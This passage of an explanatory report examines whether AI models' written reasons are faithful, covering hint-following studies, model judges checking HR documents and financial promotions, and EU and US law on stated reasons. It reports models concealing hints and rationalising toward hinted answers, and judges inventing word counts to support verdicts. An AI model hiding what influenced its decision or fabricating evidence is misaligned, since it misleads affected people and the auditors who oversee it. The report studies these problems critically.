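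Training can also change how a model hides an influence. Dhoot and colleagues compared four stages in the training of OLMo-3, an open model. The model followed hints most often after the stage in which it learned from example answers, but it was also most open about doing so. It sometimes worked out the right answer and then described its decision to give the hinted one instead. After the next stage, which used pairs of better and worse answers, it followed fewer hints but concealed more of them. It would rework its argument to reach the hinted answer and present the result as its own. The study covers only one model family, but it shows that a model can follow fewer hints without giving more honest reasons.

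### What an omission proves

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that hint tests count incomplete explanations as unfaithful, even though a short text cannot list everything that affected a model's answer. For some models, more than half of the explanations that omitted a hint were faithful according to other tests. When the researchers gave the models more computation to answer, the explanations mentioned hints in up to 90% of cases in some settings. They also found that an unmentioned hint could affect the answer by changing which arguments the model wrote down.

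*Thought Branches* (2025) describes one way a hint could influence a model's answer without being mentioned in its reasoning. The hint may slightly bias many steps instead of causing one obvious error. Each step might then be a real part of how the model reached its answer.

The objection is right that an omission alone does not make the stated reason fabricated. A loan decision that cites debt and omits religion may have depended on both. To show that the debt was a fabricated reason, an auditor would also have to change the debt and find that the verdict stayed the same. But a partial explanation can still mislead. An applicant who reads only about her debts will try to reduce them, and will not learn that she has grounds to complain of discrimination.

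A stated reason can justify a verdict it did not produce, but only if the criterion is precise. If a lender rejects everyone whose debts exceed 40% of income, a ratio of 45% justifies rejection whatever influenced the model. But when the rule only requires "manageable" debt, the same ratio can support either verdict, as it did for Claude Sonnet 4, and the unmentioned factor may decide the case. Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that written reasoning is more useful for finding flawed answers than for certifying good ones.

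People also rationalise their decisions. A grants officer who dislikes an applicant may reject them and cite the budget, perhaps without realising that dislike influenced the decision. The experiments in this section tested only models, so they do not show whether models or people give more faithful reasons. No official has perfect self-knowledge, so it would be unreasonable to demand it from a model.

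But institutions use more than an official's own account. Lawyers could question Justin Fox under oath about what he meant by DEI, and his answers revealed a criterion that wasn't in the spreadsheets. A model questioned afterwards writes a new explanation, which may have little to do with what caused its decision, as Hao and colleagues found.

Models are also easier to test than human officials because they have no memory of earlier trials when each is run in a new conversation. An official who saw one application twice with a different name would probably notice, but an auditor can give a model both versions a thousand times.

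## Experiments on model judges that check compliance

Organisations also use model judges to check whether other AI systems follow their rules. A company might have one model write staff appraisals and another check that each is under 200 words and has a constructive tone. A judge that sees the same appraisal twice should return the same verdict, ideally for the same reason. Verdict stability is how often repeated runs on one item return the same verdict, and reasoning stability is how often they give the same justification. Unlike a test of faithfulness, a test of stability leaves the input unchanged.

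Shergadwala (2026), in *The Stability Trap*, tested model judges on two human-resources applications. The judges almost always repeated their verdicts, but for some rules they rarely repeated their reasons.

### Thirty rules for appraisals and career statements

Shergadwala, who works at the enterprise software company Workday, used fictional employees to avoid exposing real people's data. Gemini 3 Pro generated 80 employee profiles. Four other models turned 50 of the profiles into performance reviews and 30 into "career vision statements", short motivational texts about an employee's ambitions. They produced four versions for each profile, or 320 documents in total.

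The same four models then acted as judges: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Llama 3.1 405B and a DeepSeek model with only 8 billion parameters. Each judge marked every document 90 times, with the randomness setting at its minimum.

The rules were 30 yes-or-no questions. Sixteen were objective, with verifiable answers, such as whether a review contained at most 200 words. The other 14 were subjective, such as whether the feedback was "clear and direct". The instructions for each question were to give a brief justification and then answer "Yes" or "No". Shergadwala left out conditional rules, such as "If the employee is ready for promotion, mention it", because a missing sentence could mean either that the condition did not apply or that the application had broken the rule.

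### The same verdict with different word counts

To calculate reasoning stability, Shergadwala sorted the justifications from repeated runs into groups that gave the same evidence:

reasoning stability = runs in the largest group ÷ all runs × 100%

Suppose a judge checks 20 times whether one review is under the 200-word limit and answers "yes" every time. In four runs it writes that the review has 185 words, and no other figure appears more than three times. Verdict stability is 20 ÷ 20, or 100%, but reasoning stability is 4 ÷ 20, or 20%.

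Software sorted the justifications. It extracted the number from those about word counts, the quoted words from those that relied on a quotation, and the whole statement, minus filler words, from most others. It then grouped extracts that were almost identical in meaning according to a small language model.

The table shows a selection of the rules, averaged over all the judges and documents.

| Rule | Type | Verdict stability | Reasoning stability |
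|---|---|---|---|
| Review has at most 200 words | Objective | 99.6% | 19.4% |
| Career statement has at most 500 words | Objective | 99.99% | 29.8% |
| Career statement feels "action-oriented" | Subjective | 100% | 35.2% |
| Review avoids absolute terms such as "always" | Subjective | 100% | 46.5% |
| Review has a constructive tone | Subjective | 100% | 70.9% |
| Headline works as a punchy slogan | Subjective | 99.95% | 83.3% |
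| Career statement names at least two listed skills | Objective | 100% | 92.3% |
| Review quotes at least two project examples | Objective | 100% | 95.9% |

The judges gave their least stable reasons for the rule "at most 200 words", which has almost no borderline cases. They were far more consistent about "constructive tone", which is a vaguer criterion. Vague criteria therefore cannot be the only cause of unreliable justifications.

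Shergadwala attributes the variation in reasons to the judge having many pieces of evidence to choose from. A profile lists only a few project examples, so a judge that looks for them will usually quote the same ones. A career statement may contain a dozen energetic verbs, so a judge can cite "transform" in one run and "lead" in the next. For word counts, the judge produces a plausible number rather than a reliable one, because models process text as tokens and do not count words unless they work through them one by one.

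Variation in the word counts is worse than variation in the cited words. "Transform" and "lead" may both appear in the statement, so both justifications can be true. But a review has only one correct word count, so the number of runs that give it can't exceed the number that give the most common count. If the software extracted the numbers properly, a reasoning stability of 19% means that at most about one justification in five gave the right count and the rest contained an invented detail.

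The verdicts may still have been right. If a review has 150 words, "185 words" is a false reason for a correct "Yes", and the mistake could change the verdict only when the true length is close to the limit. But an auditor who reads a single run will see a precise figure that looks like a measurement, with no sign that the next run would have given 192. "Probably under 200 words, but I have not counted" would have been more honest. Shergadwala recommends using ordinary code for word counts and other exact checks.

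### What the stability figures leave out

Shergadwala did not compare the verdicts with correct answers, and says that a model can be consistently wrong. A judge that always answered "Yes" would have a verdict stability of 100%. This is a concern here because most documents passed on at least some of the rules, and Shergadwala asks whether the judges were defaulting to "Yes". He suggests that they invented evidence "retroactively" to support that default. The experiment cannot establish this, because the prompt asked for the justification before the answer and nobody tested whether a different count would have changed the verdict.

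One of the rules shows that judges can give stable verdicts on a badly written criterion. The application's instructions said that reviews should focus on observable behaviour "rather than personality traits". The judges were asked, "Does the strengths summary account for personality traits?" If a review followed the instruction, a judge could reasonably answer "No", because the review leaves personality out, or "Yes", because it treats personality as instructed. The scoring counted only "Yes" as compliance. Each judge nevertheless repeated its answer in every run on every document. These scores measure only each judge's agreement with itself, so two judges could have read the question in opposite ways and both scored 100%.

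Differences in wording can also lower measured reasoning stability. The software had to be strict enough to separate "155" from "156", and Shergadwala applied the same strictness to prose. The software may therefore have counted "the tone is supportive throughout" and "the review encourages the employee" as different reasons, although most readers would call them the same. The scores for subjective rules are probably too low as a result, but it is unclear by how much.

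The score also depends on the number of runs. For the 200-word limit, it was 33% with five runs and 21% with thirty. With five runs, the largest group contains at least one run, so the score cannot fall below 20% even if every reason is different. A comparison between two judges is fair only if both had the same number of runs.

### Close calls and reworded policies

Other experiments found much less stable verdicts. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) describes a pilot in which Gemini 2.5 Pro compared two models' answers to 50 prompts, ten times each, again with randomness at its minimum. Gemini gave the same verdict in all ten runs for 40 prompts. On the other ten, pairs of runs disagreed about a third of the time. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), 21.2% of outcomes for individual prompts changed when the researchers reran a judge without altering anything.

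The difference probably comes mainly from the items. The 21.2% figure comes from comparisons between two almost evenly matched models, so many of them were close. Most of the HR documents may have passed their rules easily. An agency that measures stability on easy cases will therefore learn little about the borderline ones, where a repeated run is most likely to give a different verdict.

Part of the difference may also come from how agreement is calculated. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* describes running a judge five times and measuring agreement as the share of the ten possible pairs of verdicts that match. If four verdicts are "yes" and one is "no", six of the ten pairs match, so agreement is 60%. If agreement were instead the share of runs that gave the most common verdict, it would be 80%.

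The overall result hardly changed in either experiment. The same model won all ten runs of the pilot, and the total score in the larger test moved by about one percentage point. That reassures a developer who wants to know which model is better, but not a grant applicant, who is affected only by the verdict on their own application.

Identical reruns also cannot show how much a verdict depends on the wording of the rule. *JudgeSense* (2026) compared 25 judges' answers to reworded requests with their answers to exact repeats. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, especially one that used an ordered scale.

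*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) describes a judge that assessed the same action under four wordings of a policy. An AI agent had taken information from a public health website and posted it on a blog. The judge called this safe under the original policy. It also called it safe when the researchers rewrote the policy in the passive voice, this time describing the action as harmless paraphrasing for educational purposes. When the researchers replaced some words with synonyms, such as "is prohibited from" for "must not", the judge called the action unsafe because the agent had posted copyrighted content without authorisation. When they moved an exception to the start of the policy, the judge again called the action unsafe, but cited the rule against sharing "private/confidential information". That citation was unsupported, since the website was public.

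Even a judge with a carefully written policy can be very inaccurate. In *PROBE* (2026), two of the researchers labelled 207 cases in which an AI agent might have broken one of four policies, and found violations in 42. The judge flagged 159 cases, including 38 of those 42, so its precision was 24%. It agreed with the human labels on 40% of cases, whereas a judge that never flagged anything would have agreed on 80%. For one policy, which the researchers rated critical, none of the judge's flags were correct.

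### Cryptoasset promotions and "good outcomes"

Some regulators set broad principles instead of exact rules. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority requires financial promotions to be "fair, clear and not misleading", and its Consumer Duty requires firms to "deliver good outcomes for retail customers". Both standards are vague. A promotion can contain every required warning and still mislead, so a program that searches for the warnings cannot determine whether the promotion complies.

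*A Four-Axis Trustworthiness Benchmark for LLM-as-Judge in Principle-Based Regulation* (Sarkar, 2026) tested whether a language model could judge compliance with a regulatory principle. The benchmark contains 168 fictional cryptoasset promotions. Of these, 100 are ordinary cases and the rest are reworded, borderline or manipulated. The main judge, GPT-OSS-120B, received the principle, examples of statements that meet or fail it, and the promotion.

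On the ordinary promotions, the judge was right 96% of the time about "fair, clear and not misleading" and 74% of the time about "good outcomes". These figures are rough because there were only about 40 promotions for each principle, and the interval for the second figure runs from 62% to 87%. A second judge, Kimi K2.6, mostly agreed with the first about "fair, clear and not misleading", with agreement of 0.85 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their agreement about "good outcomes" was only 0.49, although it was higher on a smaller set of reworded promotions.

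The judge misclassified a quarter of the promotions on "good outcomes", mostly because its cut-off differed from the benchmark's. It still put them in nearly the right order. Given one compliant and one non-compliant promotion chosen at random, it would score the compliant one higher 98% of the time. A vague principle produces this kind of disagreement because "good outcomes" does not specify how good an outcome has to be.

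The test may overstate how well the judge performs. GPT-OSS-120B also wrote the promotions, after Sarkar told it whether each should comply, and Sarkar used that instruction as the correct answer. Promotions written this way may be clearer than real ones, and a model may recognise its own idea of compliance more easily. No outside expert checked the labels. Sarkar also excluded the 7% to 16% of ordinary cases in which the judge's output was too badly formatted to read, but a regulator could not leave such cases out.

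### When 95% confidence means 70%

The judge also stated how likely each promotion was to comply. A judge is calibrated if these probabilities match the facts, so that about 70% of the promotions to which it gives a 70% chance really do comply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge assesses 100 promotions and uses only two levels of confidence:

| Stated chance of compliance | Promotions | Compliant | Gap |
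|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 42 (70%) | 25 points |
| 5% | 40 | 10 (25%) | 20 points |

The usual measure is expected calibration error, which averages the gaps and gives more weight to larger groups:

0.60 × 0.25 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.23

A perfectly calibrated judge would score zero, but Sarkar's judge scored between 0.22 and 0.27 before any correction because its stated probabilities were too close to 0 or 1. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) describes overconfidence as a known tendency of model judges. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) studied it in 14 models, using the same measure and others.

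Poor calibration matters most when an organisation uses confidence to decide which cases a person should check. In the example, the judge's confidence is at least 95% for every verdict, so a firm that sends cases to a reviewer only when confidence is below 90% would send none. Yet the judge's verdict is wrong for 28 of the 100 promotions (18 that it passed and 10 that it failed).

Sarkar corrected the probabilities with a method called Platt scaling. It replaces each stated probability s with

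1 ÷ (1 + e^−(as + b))

where a and b are numbers chosen to fit a set of cases with known answers, in this study 20 promotions. In the example, a = 2.16 and b = −1.21 would turn 95% into 70% and 5% into 25%. The calibration error then falls to almost zero, and the firm's reviewer would receive all 100 cases. On the benchmark's remaining promotions, the correction reduced the error to 0.04 for "fair, clear and not misleading" and 0.10 for "good outcomes".

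The correction does not make the judge more accurate. In the example, the judge passes the same 60 promotions and fails the same 40, so 28 verdicts are still wrong. The correction also doesn't change the judge's written reasons. A firm that adopts it needs cases with trustworthy labels, and may need new cases for each criterion. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) notes that earlier research on judges' confidence had not tested whether a correction fitted on one task works on another.

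### "A strong baseline, not a deployable assessor"

Sarkar had three reasons for using this phrase for the judge, even though it was the most accurate method on ordinary promotions. Its uncorrected confidence was too poorly calibrated to read as a probability. Firms could mislead it by adding reassuring phrases to a promotion that still broke the principle. It also explained its verdicts in prose, which didn't let a regulator work out how much each piece of evidence had contributed.

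Sarkar's alternative compares a promotion with stored examples of compliant and non-compliant statements and uses a fixed formula to combine the similarities into a score. A regulator can delete any example and recalculate the score to learn exactly how much that example mattered. The resulting explanations are faithful because the formula is the entire decision process.

But the formula's verdicts were barely better than guesses. The version that counted keywords was right 54% and 52% of the time on the two principles, and three versions that used more sophisticated measures of similarity were right 50% of the time. The explanations accurately described how the formula had reached these verdicts. The language model was usually right, but it could not show how it had reached its verdicts.

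Sarkar also combined the two, using the formula's verdict when its confidence was high and the language model's verdict otherwise. Average accuracy was 80%, compared with 85% for the language model alone. The language model still decided 89% of the promotions, so only about one verdict in nine came with an exact explanation.

### Whether models know which rules are checkable

Code can handle word counts and a model can handle tone, but someone has to sort the rules first. Shergadwala had people check the sorting. An AI agent that works under thousands of regulations may have to sort them automatically, and a firm might use a language model to do this.

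*Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) tested whether models can tell which conditions in a rule require judgment. The rules came from six sources and were split into 832 conditions. Four models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and two versions of Claude) labelled each condition "decidable" if a fixed procedure could settle it from stated facts, and "judgment" if it required interpretation. For example, a rule may require a firm to disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. Code can check the deadline by comparing two dates, but deciding whether a conflict is "material" takes judgment.

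Using a model judge to check the three-day deadline wastes money and risks the kind of invented number that Shergadwala found. Using code to decide what is "material" is a worse error, because the code might approve any disclosure that mentions a conflict, and the record would then show a passed check that nobody had really made.

The models' agreement on easy cases was at least 0.92, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement between pairs of models fell to between 0.20 and 0.50 on conditions from the EU's AI Act and from guidance by FINRA, which oversees US brokers. At least one model dissented on 65% of the AI Act conditions. The table shows each model's errors, with some percentages calculated from Rhodes's other results.

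| Model | Regulations: judgment called decidable | Regulations: decidable called judgment | Credit agent's rules: judgment called decidable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 74% | 71% |
| Claude Opus | 6% | 54% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet | 22% | 12% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 37% | 24% | 46% |

GPT-4o was the most cautious model on regulations and the least cautious on the rules of a working AI agent that handles credit. Rhodes suggests that the agent's rules look mechanical. One of them forbids setting the "customer_consent_logged" field to "True" without explicit consent. Code can easily read that field, but the agent fills it in, so the check would only confirm what the agent wrote about its own conduct.

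The figures for the credit agent should be treated with caution because they rest on 24 conditions, 20 of which came from rules that called for both a fixed check and a judgment. Counting these 20 as decidable leaves only four conditions, and GPT-4o got three of them wrong. For the regulations, the labels treated as correct came from another language model. When one person sorted 53 whole FINRA rules instead, the models again disagreed with one another, but all four erred mainly on the side of caution. The finding that models lean in opposite directions may therefore depend on splitting rules into small parts.

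Rhodes argues that the disagreement reflects a fault in the models rather than sensible doubt, partly because they gave confident, opposite answers instead of hedging. This argument is weak because the prompt gave models no way to report that a condition was borderline, even though Rhodes concedes that "decidable" is itself a somewhat vague criterion. A better argument is that some models changed their labels when the researcher put neutral wording around a condition. GPT-4o did so for 44% of the disputed conditions and 7% of the clear ones. Llama, however, changed its labels slightly more often on the clear conditions.

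More detailed instructions made the models agree more often, but did not reliably make them correct. Rhodes added a four-step procedure, five rules for difficult cases and eight worked examples. The share of AI Act conditions on which the models disagreed fell from 65% to 34%. Across both sets of regulations, the models now agreed on 71 conditions that they had previously disagreed on, and their shared answer was correct for 57.7% of them. A majority vote had previously scored 49.3%, but labelling all 71 "decidable" would have scored 74.6%. When Rhodes replaced the eight examples with eight others, equally correct, the models came to agree on a partly different set of conditions, and their shared answer was correct for 75.9% of them. A firm that wrote only one set of examples would see the models agree, but would not know whether their accuracy was closer to 57.7% or 75.9%.

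Rhodes's remedy is to have a model write the code that a condition seems to need, and then test the code. For instance, the code must use records that the agent cannot edit, and it must return the same result when someone rewords a record. Of the credit agent's 73 conditions, this procedure accepted 20 for automatic checking, three of them wrongly. Accepting every condition that all four models classified as decidable would have meant accepting 41, seven of them wrongly. The tests therefore reduced mistakes mostly by accepting fewer conditions, and the error rate among accepted conditions hardly changed (15% against 17%).

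Rhodes also tested whether unstable answers could identify conditions that need judgment. Some of the code relied on a model to read facts from a record, such as whether the agent had given advice on restructuring a debt. If that reading took judgment, one might expect repeated attempts to disagree. Rhodes repeated each reading five times, with the randomness setting turned up, for the 20 conditions that had reached this stage. The amount of disagreement was no better than chance for separating decidable conditions from those that needed judgment. For example, the model gave the same answer every time on whether the agent had given advice, although what counts as "advice" is open to interpretation.

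## What the law requires of a stated reason

Someone who loses a loan, a grant or a social media account may receive a well-written reason that a model made up. Whether that reason satisfies the law depends on which law applies. The European Union (EU) has several rules on automated decisions. In the United States, a much older rule governs the reasons federal agencies give for their actions.

### Notices about removed posts

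Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires an online platform that restricts a post or suspends an account to send the user a "clear and specific" statement of reasons. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes these statements as a tool to help users understand and potentially challenge decisions.

According to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, the statement must include "the facts and circumstances relied on in taking the decision" and disclose any use of automated means. If the platform considers the post illegal, it must also name the legal ground and explain why the post falls under it. A similar duty applies to posts that break the platform's own terms.

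A notice that mentions only "community standards", as in Meta's unexplained bans, falls short of what the law requires. *Beschwerde Moderationsentscheidungen gegen Facebook Art. 17 und 24 DSA* (2025), a complaint by the German civil rights organisation Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, argues that the platform must identify the specific content and give enough detail for the user to understand the factual basis for the decision. This is one party's reading, but it fits the wording of the law.

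An invented reason is harder to assess. Suppose a user writes that a referee "should be fired into the sun", and the platform removes the post and tells her that she threatened him with a weapon. If the moderation model misread the post, the notice accurately reports what the platform relied on, and an appeal can correct the mistake. If instead a classifier flagged the word "fired" and a second model made up the weapon while writing the notice, the platform never relied on a weapon, so the notice breaches Article 17 even if the removal was proper. The user cannot tell which happened because the notice is the same in both cases.

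Platforms also send their statements automatically to a public database run by the Commission, as *Trading nuance for scale* (2025) describes. Researchers can use the database to count how often a platform cites each ground. But the law bars personal data from it, and an entry does not normally include the post, so researchers cannot check whether the stated reason was true of the post.

### The procedure "actually applied" to a credit score

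The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted this phrase in the leading case, *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), better known as *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

A customer in Austria could not get a mobile phone contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor credit risk (Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*). An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not told her enough about the logic of the assessment, or adequately explained why it could not. Another Austrian court, responsible for enforcing that decision, asked the CJEU what the company had to do in practice.

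The Court ruled that she could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, as quoted by datenschutz notizen. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and must give her enough information to contest the decision. A complex formula would not be enough. The Court suggested that a company might instead tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which decides how much she may see.

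The words "actually applied" rule out a fabricated justification. A lender that cites a customer's debts as its reason when its model relied on her postcode has not described the principles it applied, even if her debts are real and large.

A lender that uses a language model can easily describe the procedure, including the data, the prompt and what staff did with the answer. It cannot find the principles by copying the model's justification, because models often omit factors that changed their verdicts. Under the Court's suggestion, the lender can instead rerun the model with lower debts and report how often the verdict changes. A lender could still mislead the customer by choosing which changes to report, for instance by testing her debts but never her postcode.

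The right mainly covers fully automated decisions about individuals that have legal or similarly serious effects. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court held that a credit score can count as such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, so having an official approve whatever the model recommends may not avoid the rule. The right does not cover a publisher whose novel is removed from a school library, or a museum that loses a grant, because neither has personal data at stake.

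### The right to explanation in the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also applies when a person makes the final decision. It covers decisions based on the output of most "high-risk" systems listed in an annex to the Act, including systems used in hiring, education, credit and public benefits. Anyone seriously affected by such a decision can ask the organisation that used the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

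A fabricated justification would not meet the first requirement, which is to explain the system's role. The organisation knows that role without asking the model, and could say, for example, that the model recommended refusal and an officer approved it in ten seconds. The second requirement, to explain the main elements of the decision, is weaker because an organisation could present the model's stated reasons as those elements, and Article 86 does not specify how anyone should check that they were.

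The right was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to the uses listed in the annex, the ones relevant to Article 86.

It is less clear whether the right itself has been postponed. The Commission had proposed to postpone the parts of the Act that define high-risk systems and set duties for them, but Article 86 is in a later chapter on remedies. This suggests that the right formally began in August 2026 but depends on a definition that does not yet apply. If someone invoked it before December 2027, the organisation would probably argue that no system qualifies as high-risk.

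### The grounds an agency gave when it acted

US courts judge a federal agency's action on the grounds the agency gave when it acted. The rule comes from *SEC v. Chenery* (1943). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, had refused to let a company's managers benefit from shares they bought while the company was reorganising, saying that earlier court decisions required this. The Supreme Court found that they did not, and refused to uphold the order on the different grounds the SEC offered in court. The SEC then reconsidered, reached the same result for reasons based on its own experience, and won when the case returned to the Court in 1947.

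Under the rule, an agency can therefore reach the same result again, but its lawyers and officials cannot defend the original decision with a better reason supplied afterwards. In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents* (2020), the Supreme Court allowed an agency to elaborate on its original reasons but required it to make a new decision to rely on new reasons.

An agency that asked a model to write a defence of last year's decision would break this rule, however good the defence. The rule helps less when the record contains several reasons from the time. For example, the humanities grantees' letters gave one ground and the spreadsheets gave another. The 2026 ruling did not decide whether either was an adequate explanation.

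Courts also examine whether the reason is sound. Under *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), an agency acts unlawfully if its explanation contradicts the evidence before it or fails to connect the facts with its choice. An invented detail fails the first test, and an unsupported match, such as the rationale that linked the plastics industry to "DEI", fails the second. These rules bind federal agencies, so they would not apply to an Iowa school district or a private lender.

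### A reason that no official held

A reason that a model writes before the agency acts easily meets *Chenery*'s timing requirement. Nor is it necessarily a problem that a model wrote it, because officials often sign text drafted by their staff. If an official reads the file, checks the model's draft and agrees with it, the reason becomes her own.

Suppose instead that she signs 500 refusals without reading them. The record contains a reason for each one, written before the decision, but no person relied on any of them. If a reason is also true and relevant, a court would probably accept it, because courts presume that officials have done their jobs properly and rarely ask how they reached a decision.

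One exception is *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). The government said it wanted a citizenship question on the census to help enforce voting rights. Internal documents showed that the Secretary of Commerce had decided to add the question long before, then looked for a department to request it. The Supreme Court called the stated reason contrived and sent the decision back. Someone who obtained an agency's prompts and logs could make a similar argument about a reason written by a model.

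The comparison is imperfect because the Secretary had his own purposes, while the official who signed the 500 refusals had none. Her only real reason was that the model's output was "refuse". A court could treat that as the agency's reason and ask whether relying on the model was sensible. The agency would then have to produce its tests of the model's accuracy, and the well-written sentence in each file would matter much less.

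An official who reads every rationale may still exercise little judgment. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) studied how people respond to a model's legal advice. Article 16 of the DSA lets users report content they consider illegal, but they must explain why. The study's 450 participants, all in Germany, saw a mock social media feed with ten harmless posts and two that broke German criminal law. One group worked alone. A second received one suggested legal provision with a short rationale, and a third received arguments for and against several provisions. The advice to the second and third groups was right for one illegal post and deliberately wrong for the other.

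| | One suggestion with a rationale | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the right provision when the advice was right | 87% | 82% |
| Chose the right provision when the advice was wrong | 46% | 74% |
| Median time when the advice was right | 3 min 24 s | 3 min 56 s |

More than half of the people who received a single wrong suggestion therefore chose the wrong provision. They were members of the public. Experienced officials might do better, though they would also have more cases to get through. The other assistant's result is harder to interpret because it gave stronger arguments for the wrong provision than for the alternatives, some of which had only placeholder text. A more balanced assistant might have helped more.

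Although choices improved, two coders who rated the written explanations found no reliable difference between the three groups. According to the paper's abstract, a single suggestion "can degrade" these explanations, but the results do not support that. Sekwenz and colleagues suggest that weighing arguments helps people change their choice but does not teach them to justify it.

Well-written text is also poor evidence that anyone reasoned. Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein compare a judge's written opinion with a student's exam essay in *Generative Misinterpretation* (*Harvard Journal on Legislation*, 2026). A good essay used to be fair evidence that the student knew the subject, because there was hardly any other way to produce one. Readers likewise took a good opinion as evidence that the judge had reasoned about the case, and language models have weakened both inferences.

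They add that a sound written justification is enough in some fields but not in law. A valid proof is still valid if it came to a mathematician in a dream. But if a judge reveals that she followed a divine message, her decision loses its authority even if the published opinion is flawless, because the parties were entitled to a decision reached by legal reasoning. The article is about judges, but the argument also applies to the 500 refusals, because the parties in those cases were entitled to a decision by the agency.

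### Asking a model what a legal term means

Some lawyers and judges have proposed using language models to interpret contracts and statutes. Judge Newsom, for example, asked models whether installing a trampoline counts as "landscaping." Grimmelmann and colleagues repeated several of these experiments and found that irrelevant changes could reverse the answers.

One case concerned a prenuptial agreement in which millions of dollars depended on how long the marriage had lasted. The agreement counted the years until either spouse filed for divorce, but the wife had filed, withdrawn and filed again years later. In an earlier experiment, an OpenAI model asked which filing counted had favoured "second" over "first" by more than 100 to 1. A later version of the model favoured "first" by more than 2 to 1.

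The wording of the answer also mattered. In GPT-3.5's output, "first" was twice as likely as "second" in the phrase "the ___ filing", but "second" was five times as likely as "first" in "the date of the ___ filing". When the question was multiple-choice, GPT-3.5 gave option A a probability of 91% whether A was the first filing or the second. Claude 3 Sonnet also favoured A both times, so two models could agree for a reason unrelated to the contract.

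The researchers asked GPT-3.5 Newsom's two questions about landscaping and the trampoline. It answered "not typically", whereas Newsom had been told "yes". The model's answer to the second question depended partly on incidental wording in its answer to the first. If its definition of landscaping ended a list with "or other elements" instead of "or other features", the ratio of "yes" to "no" answers to the second question rose by 71%.

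More technical methods were no more reliable. Another experiment had used ten models' numerical representations of words to test whether "flood" in an insurance policy covers man-made floods. Reasonable changes to two defaults in its code produced four different results. One contradicted the court's decision in the real case, one supported it, one was inconclusive and one failed the experiment's own quality check.

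Most of these models are old, and not all of them were unstable. Claude 3 Opus chose the second filing in both versions of the multiple-choice question. Newer models may well be steadier. But Grimmelmann and colleagues also object that nobody has shown that a model's predictions about text measure what people mean by a legal term. Better stability would not answer that objection, because even a perfectly stable answer about "landscaping" could be a case of ambiguity collapse.

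### True reasons for a racist system

Requiring reasons to be true and easy to check does not guarantee that they reveal how a system makes decisions. Zhou and Joachims showed this in *How to Explain and Justify Almost Any Decision* (2023), using simplified records of people arrested in Broward County, Florida. The records came from ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend.

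A hypothetical organisation rates defendants as low or high risk and wants to defend every rating. Each justification must be simple, citing no more than two or three facts about the defendant. It must also be verifiable, meaning that past records show people who shared those facts reoffending significantly more or less often than everyone else. The facts must be true of the defendant and support the rating. No justification may mention race, sex or age.

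The organisation searched every combination of facts in 4,937 past cases and kept all those that passed the statistical test. This exploits the multiple comparisons problem, in which some combinations pass by chance when enough are tested. Many of the patterns may also be real, but real patterns can conflict. For example, a defendant could have few earlier convictions, which suggests a low risk, and face a type of charge that suggests a high one. The organisation cites whichever fact supports its rating.

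When a justification could use up to three facts, 850 of the 1,235 test cases (69%) had a usable justification for either rating. Zhou and Joachims then tried to defend four rating systems. One used the original COMPAS ratings, one ranked defendants by race, one perfectly predicted who would reoffend, and one was random.

| Rating system | Ratings with a usable justification | Sufficiency | Sufficiency if justifications may cite race |
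|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92% | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Racist | 88% | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| Perfect | 92% | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Random | 83% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A defendant whom the racist system had rated high risk would usually receive a reason that was true of him and supported by public records, but that had played no part in his rating. He could check the reason carefully and find nothing wrong.

An auditor who can compare many cases does somewhat better. Sufficiency measures how consistently the stated reasons fit the decisions:

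sufficiency of a justification = cases it describes that received the same rating ÷ all cases it describes

Suppose a system justifies a low rating with "no juvenile convictions". If that reason applies to 300 defendants and 200 of them were rated low, its sufficiency is 0.67. The table gives the average sufficiency over all justified cases. The racist system scored only slightly lower than the perfect one because any short reason leaves out a great deal, so a low score does not prove bad faith.

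The last column shows a better test. When auditors wrote their own justifications and allowed them to cite race, sufficiency rose from 0.62 to 0.92 for the racist system and barely changed for the others. This test required the cases and decisions, but not the organisation's explanations. Zhou and Joachims conclude that access to outcomes may be more useful for detecting discrimination than a right to an explanation.

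The racist system was easy to detect because it used only race. A system that gave race a small weight would produce a smaller jump. The justifications also came from a fixed template, not a language model. A language model can write about any detail in a long document, so it would probably have more true reasons to choose from, and a vague criterion would let more of them count.

### Justification without explanation

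Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, argue that it is a mistake to demand the real reasons for a model's decision. They distinguish a motivating reason, which moves someone to act, from a normative reason, which shows that the act was right. They argue that tools for explaining complex models are supposed to provide motivating reasons but cannot, so organisations should offer normative reasons instead. On this view, people can trust a model that is reliable and whose decisions are justifiable, even if nobody can explain how it works.

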